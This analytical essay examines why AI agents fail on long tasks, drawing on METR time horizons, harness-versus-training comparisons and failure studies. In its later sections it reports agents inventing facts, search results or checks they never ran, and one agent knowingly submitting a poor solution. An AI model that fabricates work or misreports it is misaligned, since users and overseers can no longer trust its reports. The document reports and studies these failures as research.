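Difficulty rose almost steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. An increase in a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. On all 12 measures they used, their curves predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's curve with one slope for all models. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. They don't dispute the exponential trend in METR's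 series, and a direct plot of their own ability estimates, after rescaling, was almost identical to METR's.

A constant failure rate per minute can't produce a flat stretch like this. At that constant rate, an agent that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute tasks, because the longer task has 15 times as many chances to fail. So in this range, tasks that took humans longer were not harder for models.

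The way METR timed the tasks may be part of the explanation. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so human time is a poor measure of how much work these tasks contain. The steep rise in difficulty below two minutes may also be partly artificial, since METR's shortest tasks are single questions from a separate collection, while its longer ones put an agent in a working environment. Above 30 minutes, where difficulty does rise with time, the analysis can't separate the effect of more steps from that of harder ones.

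Nguyen and Fithian also looked at repeated attempts at the same task, which give clearer evidence. If the failures came from chance slips at a rate set by the task's length, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have ended in all successes or all failures, but 83% did. METR's GPT-5 example therefore reflects a general pattern, in which a model usually either can or can't do a given task. An agent that overlooks the tax rule every time will fail every attempt at the upgrade, whether the shop has four files or 40.

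### Same length, different work

Agents' time horizons vary widely between kinds of work, which would be surprising if the length of a task were the main obstacle. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on programming, mathematics contests and science questions, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate websites or a computer desktop. Each estimate is rough because the study used less detailed data than METR's main series, and in some cases only a model's overall score. METR (2026) later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world.

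The METR researcher points out that the simple version of compounding errors can't explain such differences. A version with a different error rate for each kind of step can explain them. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a desktop benchmark, reports that 75% of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent that misses 1% of its clicks and can't recover completes only half of the tasks that need 69 clicks, which may take a person just a few minutes. METR doubts that this explains the poor results on WebArena, the website benchmark, where agents could read the page's code. In either case, you can predict failure from a task's length only if you know how well the agent performs the kind of steps it involves.

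In some kinds of work, length has little effect on success. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR tested GPT-4o mini on another set of video questions, measuring only the length of the parts needed for each answer, and found no clear relationship between length and success. METR suspects that answering a question takes about the same number of steps however long the video is. If so, this supports the compounding view, which concerns the number of steps rather than minutes.

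Other results fit less well with the idea that long tasks are only longer. On SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, o1's success had no significant relationship with the price of the job, although price should roughly track the hours a job takes. METR's Thomas Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know why. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, success depended strongly on human time, and METR suspects that the long problems were harder in ways other than length. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time predicted models' success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

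A task that is harder for people can be easier for a model. Kwa and colleagues modified a task that asks for a fact from a report stored among many files. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, "AR report", found nothing because the file used "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to look for, it searched more widely.

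How long a task takes a human also depends on who does it. One task in METR's own code was to write simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 93 minutes. The models failed almost every attempt. That is a surprising failure on a very short task if the maintainer's time is the measure, but an ordinary failure on a long one if the contractor's is.

### Why people's success falls more slowly

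In METR's data, people's success declines more slowly with task length than any leading model's. Hamilton reads people's k of 0.37 as a sign that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while agents have a higher risk of random failure throughout. Ord also sees an important gap between people and agents. If they are right, length is a larger obstacle for agents than for people, as the explanations based on compounding errors and weak self-correction would predict.

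METR's way of paying people weakens this evidence. The contractors earned bonuses for successful and fast work, so they could sometimes expect to earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving to another task. Others lacked the expertise for a particular task. Because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, Kwa and colleagues expected a human horizon of around eight hours, but they measured about 1.5 hours, which they consider artificially low. People who give up for these reasons add failures at short lengths, which flattens the curve and lowers k even if nobody corrected any mistakes. Ord noted in 2025 that mixing people of different ability has the same effect.

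The estimates for individual models are also noisy. Ord was quite sure that Claude Opus 4.5 would have a k closer to that of humans, because its 50% horizon was very long for its time while its 80% horizon was only average. But its k was similar to other agents', and he wrote that this puzzled him.

### Experiments that would separate the two views

Researchers could settle much of this by running an agent many times on the same task and recording the step in each run where it first makes a mistake it never repairs. The hazard rate at any step is the share of still-sound runs that go wrong there. If an agent attempts the library upgrade 100 times and 20 runs go wrong in the first 50 steps, a constant hazard predicts that 16 of the remaining 80 will go wrong in the next 50. If only four do, the agent becomes less likely to go wrong as it goes on. If 40 do, and most of them go wrong at the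 invoices, one hard step explains more than the length of the job. Each task needs its own calculation, because pooling tasks would bring the mixture back. Wang and colleagues dated the mistakes in 95 runs, but all of those runs had failed, so their records can't show how many runs were still sound at any point.

The other test is to lengthen tasks without making them harder. Suppose the agent completes the upgrade 80% of the time in a shop with 40 files that all need the same simple change. If errors compound, it should succeed 64% of the time with 80 such files and 11% with 400. If judgement is the obstacle, success should stay near 80% and fall only when the researchers add the tax rule. They could also add that rule to a shop with four files.

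Sinha and colleagues' running sum and Kim and colleagues' puzzles did this on a small scale, and length alone hurt performance in both. But in the Towers of Hanoi test, the error rate per move hardly changed with length when every move started from a clean description. These tasks leave out the judgement and planning that the rival view depends on, so they show that length can hurt performance but not how much of the lag on real work it caused. METR's task set can't answer the question either, because METR deliberately excludes work that is long only because it is repetitive.

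## Did training or the surrounding software lengthen the tasks agents complete?

Agents' time horizons grew from minutes to many hours while researchers were still arguing about why long tasks were hard. The growth was fastest in the years when laboratories began training agents with large-scale reinforcement learning, so this training is the obvious candidate for the cause. But in the same years, developers also pre-trained larger models, let agents use more computation on each task, and built better harnesses.

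Whether training or the surrounding software lengthened the tasks matters because they address different possible causes of the lag. A better harness can keep the tax rule in the model's context until step 70, but it can't make the model recognize at step 12 that the rule affects the invoices. Training might do that, and it can also make each of the 100 steps more reliable.

### Agent training from 2024 to 2026

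OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known thinking model, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published its method. DeepSeek had made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to its model V3, mainly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming exercises. Developers then applied reinforcement learning to models that act and see the results. OpenAI trained o3, released in April 2025, to use tools while it reasons. It trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November, to keep working after compaction.

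The best-documented example from 2026 is *K2-Horizon*. The K2 Team made copies of its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, and trained each by reinforcement learning on a different kind of work, including web search, office documents and tool use. The team then merged the copies into one model and fine-tuned it on demonstrations. The reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and the fine-tuning took 8.6 days.

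The model made 128 attempts at each tool-use task and 32 at each search or office task. Each attempt received one score at the end, which could be partial for office and tool-use tasks. Making many attempts per task and giving partial scores helps when successes are rare, but credit assignment, or working out which actions led to the score, remains as hard as before.

### What the timing shows

METR's series of time horizons is consistent with this training having lengthened the tasks agents complete. Horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole series. Kwa and colleagues also found that o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, was well above the long-run trend (p = 0.006).

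GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out about 1,060 days apart, and in that time the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours, or 7.7 doublings. At the average pace of one doubling every 196 days, it would have doubled 5.4 times and reached about two and a half hours. By this rough calculation, the speed-up accounts for about 2.3 doublings, a factor of five. New methods could have contributed more than that, because the 196-day average already includes the fast years, and because progress might have slowed without those methods.

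METR's faster trend starts in January 2024, more than eight months before o1-preview was released, so reinforcement learning on long reasoning can't easily explain the first part of it.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and skill with tools. This suggests that agents made fewer errors per step and corrected a larger share of those they made. The evidence comes partly from failed runs by GPT-4 and o1. But the two models may differ in pre-training as well as in reinforcement learning, and o1 uses more computation to answer, so comparing them shows which abilities improved but not why.

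### Before and after training

Comparing one model before and after a stage of training gives better evidence. METR (2024) made this comparison before any thinking model existed, testing successive versions of GPT-4 on moderately easy agent tasks. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own improvements to prompts, tools and run-time computation added less, though METR put only modest effort into them.

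The K2 Team published scores from before and after its reinforcement learning. The model hadn't practised any tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning and merging |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 59.2 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 11.0 | 19.5 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 45.2 | 59.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a terminal) | 37.8 | 46.1 |

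Most of the gain on the office tasks came from greater reliability. During training, the share of single attempts that succeeded rose from 73% to 89%. The model could already do most of the tasks some of the time, since the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts was 91% at the start and rose to 98%. The share of attempts containing a tool call that was misformatted or used a nonexistent tool fell from 32% to 0.1%, with almost all of that improvement in the first 30 rounds. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning reduced errors at individual steps.

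The search results are less encouraging. The average score rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but that average leaves out attempts that ran past the 96,000-token limit. If those attempts count as failures, the score rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%. Training did not change the context limit, and the share of attempts that hit it rose from 14% to 22%.

After reinforcement learning, agents on Terminal-Bench still got stuck in programs, which left a problem for fine-tuning to address. Before reinforcement learning, the agent spent at least five turns in a row trying to interrupt or quit a program in 12.9% of attempts. Afterwards it still did so in 11.6%, although it had almost stopped sending exactly the same commands each time. This fits Li and Cai's finding that ordinary reinforcement learning hardly improved recovery.

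Fine-tuning cut the loops to below 1%, because the agent learned to wait for a slow program. The K2 Team traced this to the fine-tuning demonstrations, which contained many turns in which the terminal's output hadn't changed. The agent waited in 70% of these. Among the terminal examples in the last stage of mid-training, the team found 446 such turns, and the agent waited in none of them. Short tasks could also have supplied the missing examples of waiting.

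Fine-tuning raised the full score on Terminal-Bench from 46.1% to 70.2%, about three times the gain from reinforcement learning. Part of the gain from fine-tuning came from learning the rules of one harness, which rejected 3.3 of the model's responses per attempt for wrong formatting before fine-tuning and 0.1 after.

The K2 Team's 32-billion-parameter model went straight from mid-training to fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, and scored 62.6%. The 7-billion-parameter model, which did have reinforcement learning, scored 44.6%. But the fine-tuning demonstrations came from stronger models, mainly DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. If reinforcement learning gave those models some of their skill, the 32-billion-parameter model gained that skill through their demonstrations, so its score doesn't show how well a model can do without reinforcement learning.

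### Larger models

The K2 Team pre-trained several models on the same 22 trillion tokens, which helps to show the effect of size. The models with 3.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 39.7%, 44.6% and 62.6% on Terminal-Bench, although their later training differed. Sinha and colleagues also found that larger models lasted longer on the running sum. Larger models therefore probably make fewer errors per step.

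A model's size matters less than how its developers train it afterwards. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 79.8% on the same benchmark, almost ten points more than the K2 Team's 375-billion-parameter model. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* reports that a 35-billion-parameter agent beat two models of about a trillion parameters, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on five benchmarks. The researchers chose which benchmarks to highlight, and one of the five tests instruction following rather than long tasks. Even so, these results make it unlikely that performance on long tasks depends mainly on size.

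But parameter count is only one part of pre-training. The leading laboratories could also have used more text, better text or more computation, but they don't publish enough to tell whether they did. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying how much each contributed.

### The claim that the harness is the limit

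In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues write that the harness, the software surrounding the model, is "often the binding constraint" on how long a task an agent can complete, rather than the model itself. Their main evidence is that researchers have improved results by changing only the harness. They also count far more papers on coordinating agents and recovering from errors than on the basic loop in which a single agent acts, but they concede that this may only show that harnesses are cheaper to change than models. They found that an overly elaborate harness can make results worse. In July 2026 they concluded that nobody had run the controlled comparison that would settle the question.

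*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) makes a narrower, testable claim that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, changing the harness should change the results more than changing the model does. According to the paper, an experiment that varied each while holding the other fixed would refute this if the model mattered more. Limiting the claim to similar models makes it easier to defend, because their differences are small by definition. The claim therefore has little bearing on the years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, when models changed enormously.

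### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

One comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, and the score compares how many actions models and people need.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before acting.

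| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the provider's harness, the score hardly depended on reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in that harness than at maximum effort in the standard one. On games solved with both harnesses at the same effort, runs in the provider's harness used 49% fewer tokens.

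OpenAI had already found the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

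This is strong evidence that limited context and memory hurt agents' performance, and that a harness can largely fix the problem. Deleting old reasoning did no harm in Sinha and colleagues' running sum, but in these games it removed the rules the model had worked out.

Yet the model mattered at least as much as the harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the standard harness. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Replacing Sol with Astra thus added 55 points, and changing the harness added another 37, bringing Astra to 99.9%. TNW notes that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two effects. The size of each effect also depends on which change is made first. OpenAI's better harness tripled Sol's score on the public games, but left it below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for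 the average human tester.

The 37-point gap may overstate how much a harness can add to a model. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained and with compaction, and deploys them the same way. The standard harness therefore differs from the conditions Astra was trained in, which may explain some of the gap. A model trained to rely on its own written notes might lose much less in the standard harness. Only an AI company could test this, by training two versions of a model for different harnesses and running each version in both.

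### Other experiments that change only the harness

In most other experiments, the harness matters less. METR (2026) compared its harnesses with commercial coding tools to check whether its measurements understated what agents could do. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop, and in Anthropic's Claude Code, which can start sub-agents to search code or plan. It ran GPT-5 in Triframe, where several copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before each step, and in OpenAI's Codex, another simple loop with a better file editor.

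Neither Claude Code nor Codex produced a significantly longer horizon. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Codex was probably a little worse than Triframe. The commercial tools also introduced mistakes. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work for a user who didn't exist. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

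METR mentions several weaknesses in this test. Its versions of the commercial tools were rough, and it used GPT-5 instead of the version OpenAI had trained for Codex. It also expects the tools would do better if told not to give up early. Companies built the tools for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. The comparison doesn't show that every simple harness is good enough, since METR chooses one for each model after trials on a small set of tasks. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

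Later studies of coding agents also found that success varied more with the model than with the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. By the test in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, this result counts against that paper's claim, at least for these tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a similar result from a benchmark called *Agents' Last Exam*, in which five harnesses with the same model differed by 4.9 points, while 12 models in the same harness differed by 16.8. The paper warns that most such studies run each combination only once or twice, so chance may account for part of any small difference.

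Harnesses seem to have mattered more for older models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores for the same models in different harnesses on a software repair benchmark.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 points |

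Opus scored about 20 points higher with its worst harness than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with its best, so a better harness didn't make up for the difference between these models. The smaller spread in Opus's scores across harnesses has other possible explanations. Its scores come from only three harnesses, and when a model solves three quarters of the tasks, its scores have less room to vary. The survey also found that complicated harnesses were no better overall than simple ones with a good set of tools.

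The harness matters more when the model is weak or its context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a coding agent a window of only 20,480 tokens, about a tenth of the one in the library upgrade. The agent solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43, when the harness shortened old tool output as the window filled and intervened if the agent repeated itself or stalled. The same changes also helped three other models without further adjustment. Lewis made both changes at once, so the result shows that software can make up for some combination of limited context and poor self-correction, but not how much each change contributed.

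The harness in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) divides a task into subtasks, checks each one and makes a new plan if a check fails. On 11 tasks involving computer games, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.72 in an ordinary harness and 0.82 in the new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A weaker model rose from 0.45 to 0.74, slightly above Opus in the ordinary harness. The new harness supplied much of the checking and recovery that the weaker model lacked, but used more computation.

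These results suggest that a harness matters a lot when it determines whether the model has the information it needs, and little once the model has it. ARC's standard harness discarded reasoning that the games required, while METR's harnesses apparently didn't discard anything so important on its tasks. Improvements in harnesses therefore explain some large jumps on particular benchmarks better than they explain the steady rise in METR's series.

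### More computation at run time

The same experiment shows that harnesses and run-time computation are closely linked. In the new harness, the weaker model used 344 million tokens on the 11 tasks, up from 90 million, because it needed many more rounds of checking and repair, and this extra computation helped it succeed. Opus 4.7 went wrong less often, so its use fell from 188 million tokens to 106 million, and it still did better.

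METR tested whether more computation would help by raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million. Its time horizon barely changed, which suggests that this agent didn't fail for lack of tokens. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run contained 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one. With a larger budget, many of these agents would probably have continued in the wrong direction.

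Other evidence suggests that agents stop too soon. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr) describes a benchmark that gives agents ten hours to train a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some of OpenAI's coding models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, and an agent that is doing well may have more reason to continue. *EdgeBench* (2026) tried to keep agents working on 12-hour tasks. One method repeatedly started a fresh agent on the same files, with a progress file and feedback from a judge. This often beat a single continuous session that the harness also kept from ending early, but not on every task or with every model.

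These findings conflict less than they seem to. An agent that stops early may gain from more time if the task allows steady improvement and the harness gives it feedback, as when the agent is training a model. If the agent has misunderstood the problem, more time only makes the failed run longer. More computation can therefore make up for errors the agent can detect, but it doesn't make the agent better at detecting them.

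METR (2026) proposed an expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which an agent and people make the same progress. Measuring it requires plotting an agent's score against its spending. Comparing these curves for old and new models could show how much of the increase in horizons came from better models and how much from higher spending. METR's main series can't separate the two because it gives only one horizon per model.

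### Why the shares are hard to separate

Laboratories disclose little about how they train their models, and outside evaluators may not be able to say much more. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR estimated a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. It described the model as an "on-trend improvement" with no changes to its architecture or training incentives that would be critical for risk. OpenAI had shared confidential information with METR, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. The report doesn't specify whether the improvement came from more reinforcement learning, the training with compaction or something else.

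Training and harnesses also no longer vary independently. *ShellBench* (2026) compares 11 models in five harnesses on everyday tasks. In the OpenClaw harness, models typically scored within about 1.4 points of their own averages. In Claude Code, the typical deviation was 4.7 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its own average. One likely reason is that companies train their models for their own tools. If so, part of the apparent effect of a harness comes from training. The K2 Team tried to avoid fitting its model to particular tools during reinforcement learning by varying tool names and the wording of instructions, but then fine-tuned the model on one harness's format.

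A harness can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, where 1 means identical rankings. The similarity was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results, but only 0.15 on one about using websites, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58. Two harnesses with the same average score may therefore help with different difficulties, which the average would hide.

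Training may also have raised models' scores on METR's tests by teaching the kinds of task that METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR had only about 14 tasks that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and that most tasks of that length in its main source are cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning projects. OpenAI has openly trained its models for such work. The essay doesn't show that any laboratory aimed at METR's tasks, and a company would want those skills anyway. But if reinforcement learning improved mainly this kind of work, METR's time horizons would overstate how much the training helped with long tasks in general.

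The K2 Team's results suggest that the benefit of training partly carries over to other kinds of tasks. Reinforcement learning on search, office work and other tasks added 8 points on Terminal-Bench without practice on similar tasks. But the next 24 points came from fine-tuning that included demonstrations in the harness the benchmark used.

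## What still goes wrong in the agents of 2026

Agents complete far longer tasks in 2026 than they did in 2023, but they still fail often, and how they fail helps show which causes of the lag remain. If the lag comes mainly from small errors adding up, success should fall steadily as tasks get longer, whatever the kind of work. Agents with memory problems should lose information, and agents that are weak at self-correction should leave errors in place even after seeing evidence of the errors. An agent that lacks an ability should fail even at short tasks that need it.

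### Reliability on tasks of a few hours

Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes according to Blockchain News' *claude mythos hits 3 hour metr horizon*, and 4 hours according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Neither source is first-hand, but the 80% horizon is much shorter by either figure.

At a constant error rate, the 80% horizon is 0.322 of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours 9 minutes. Both reported 80% horizons are lower, and the true gap may be wider because 16 hours is a minimum. An agent with a constant error rate and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would have a 50% horizon of 9.6 hours. Mythos Preview therefore fails more often on tasks of a few hours than its success on longer ones would suggest.

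Older models had the same gap between their 50% and 80% horizons. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β), where β is the steepness of the curve. The ratio for Mythos Preview is 0.19, which implies a β of about 0.85. Hilton found an average β of 0.86 for models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models complete much longer tasks at both success rates, but the curve is about as steep as before. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a poor guide to difficulty for tasks of two to 30 minutes. That can't explain the gap, because both horizons lie well above that range.

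When an agent fails a three-hour task, a second attempt would usually fail too, because a given model either always fails or always completes most of the tasks in METR's set. If the failures were random slips, a user could run the agent twice and keep whichever result passed the checks, which would raise an 80% success rate to 96%.

Many employers would want a success rate above 80%. With the same β, Mythos Preview would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of just over an hour, and 99% of the time on tasks of about four minutes. The four-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

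### Tasks lengthened one stage at a time

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, built a benchmark called HORIZON to find out where agents break down as tasks get longer. For web and operating-system work, they started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed every time. They lengthened operating-system and database tasks by inserting steps the agent couldn't skip, such as checking a file's permissions, and web and robot tasks by joining separate jobs together. In one web task, the agent had to find out what customers thought of a brush and what two recent orders had cost.

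GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 made 3,132 attempts, and 36% succeeded. As the tasks got longer, success rates held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. In the robot tasks, where the model directs two simulated arms to move cubes, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest version to 41%, 26% and 7% on longer ones. If each version had added one more job like the first, with independent errors, the rates would have been about 86%, 79% and 74%. The combined jobs must therefore have required something that the single jobs didn't. For example, one agent tried to pick up a second cube while its gripper still held the first.

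A language model sorted the 1,995 failures into seven categories. In a planning error, the agent broke the goal down wrongly or chose the wrong action. In an instruction error, it misread or ignored part of the request. In an environment error, it didn't detect a change or failure in the system it was using.

| Kind of work | Attempts | Success | Planning errors, share of failures | Next most common failure |
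|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 767 | 24% | 75% | environment, 11% |
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40% | 37% | instruction, 26% |
| Databases | 84 | 37% | 79% | false assumption, 8% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 42% | 95% | all others together, 5% |

Memory limits caused about 11% of all failures. They caused 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude's, which more often involved the environment (33%) or the instructions (17%). Since the two models attempted similar work, longer tasks don't inevitably make a model run out of memory. Accumulated errors caused only 0.1% of the operating-system failures, about one run, and no failures elsewhere.

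That is weaker evidence against the compounding explanation than it seems, because the categories describe what went wrong and not why. In the robot tasks, the model wrote its whole plan before the arms moved and could not react, so almost any failure would count as a planning error. In a database task, the agent had to report enrolment, test results, the largest school and several other facts about a county's high schools, but it produced one query that counted the high-poverty schools. Wang, Bai and colleagues call this a planning error, but the agent could equally have lost part of the request or stopped too early.

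The labels for the causes of failures are also uncertain. Two shopping agents saw the order total they needed, $365.42, and kept leaving the page without reporting it, but the researchers attribute one case to accumulated errors and the other to a lapse of memory. Two experts who labelled 40 failures reached an agreement of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with one human was higher, at 0.84, but was also measured on only 40 failures. In one chart, memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions together account for 27.5% of failures, while the shares for each model imply about 15%.

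Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, partly because the success rates of the two models they tested converged on the longest tasks. But both models failed nearly all of those tasks, so their success rates couldn't have differed much. The experiment also tested only one small model and one mid-sized model from 2025, so it can't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

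### Wrong decisions and invented facts

In their study of 95 failed multi-agent runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues classified the first mistake that led to each failure. In 42% of runs, an agent made a wrong decision although it had enough information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact, a search result or a check it had not done, or gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real file name. In 11%, it misread or ignored what it had seen. Most of the rest began with a faulty handover between agents, a tool problem or a flawed task description.

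The types of first mistakes varied greatly between systems. In 59 runs by teams that a manager agent had assembled, 39% of the first mistakes were cases of an agent making something up. In 20% of the runs, something went wrong before the work began, mostly because the manager had passed on a garbled or different task. In 29 runs of Magentic-One, which uses a fixed team, only 7% of the first mistakes were made-up information.

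Some apparent agent failures were caused by the software around the agents. In 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs in the source collection, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. Those runs can't show what makes long tasks hard for agents.

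Wang, Wen and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have both detected and corrected the first mistake, allowing more than one safeguard per run.

| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
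| A rule that stops or redirects stalled runs | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

These are judgements about old records, and nobody has rerun the agents with the safeguards in place. A judge that sees the evidence could still misread it, as the agents did. The runs come from collections that other researchers published in 2025, so they also provide little direct evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

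Better judging matters because extra attempts help only if someone can pick the successful one. The review by Albayaydh and colleagues describes a study of ten agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results. The researchers blamed the unreliable gains from more attempts on a "verification gap", meaning that agents couldn't tell which of their attempts had solved the task. The review groups its 27 papers into six kinds of problem: tool calls, planning, long contexts, coordination, safety and measurement. The number of papers in each group, such as six on tool use and six on long contexts, reflects what researchers have studied, not how often agents fail in each way.

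One of its examples shows that planning can be difficult for reasons other than a task's length. In TravelPlanner, a test of planning multi-day trips, GPT-4 met individual requirements much more often than it met all of them at once, and only 0.6% of its final plans were acceptable. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best system combining such models with programs that checked the plan reached about 65%. The requirements interact, so choosing a hotel may break the budget or the route. An agent can therefore fail even if it remembers every requirement and can meet each one separately.

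### Research tasks inside the laboratories

In OpenAI's internal figures, which cover work that nobody designed as a test, longer tasks reduced agents' success much less than compounding errors would predict. If the error rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so a constant error rate would have meant about 21% on tasks of four to eight hours, but they achieved 35%. In March, they succeeded on 23% of the shorter tasks, which would have meant 5% on the longer ones, but they achieved 13%.

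The kind of work made more difference than its length. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run and serve models. From August to October they completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Length may still explain some of these differences, because monitoring tasks could be shorter than coding tasks.

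Naam estimates that, at 80% reliability on this work, agents complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Mythos Preview's reported 3 hours 6 minutes is about 12 times the OpenAI figure. METR's use of newcomers' working times could explain a gap of that size, although OpenAI's researchers also had newer models by October.

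METR's November 2026 update offers the most direct evidence on work with no clear right answer. METR had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Scoring an argument takes few steps and little memory, so poor judgement is not only a product of long tasks, although long tasks may require judgement more often.

### Matching the failures to their causes

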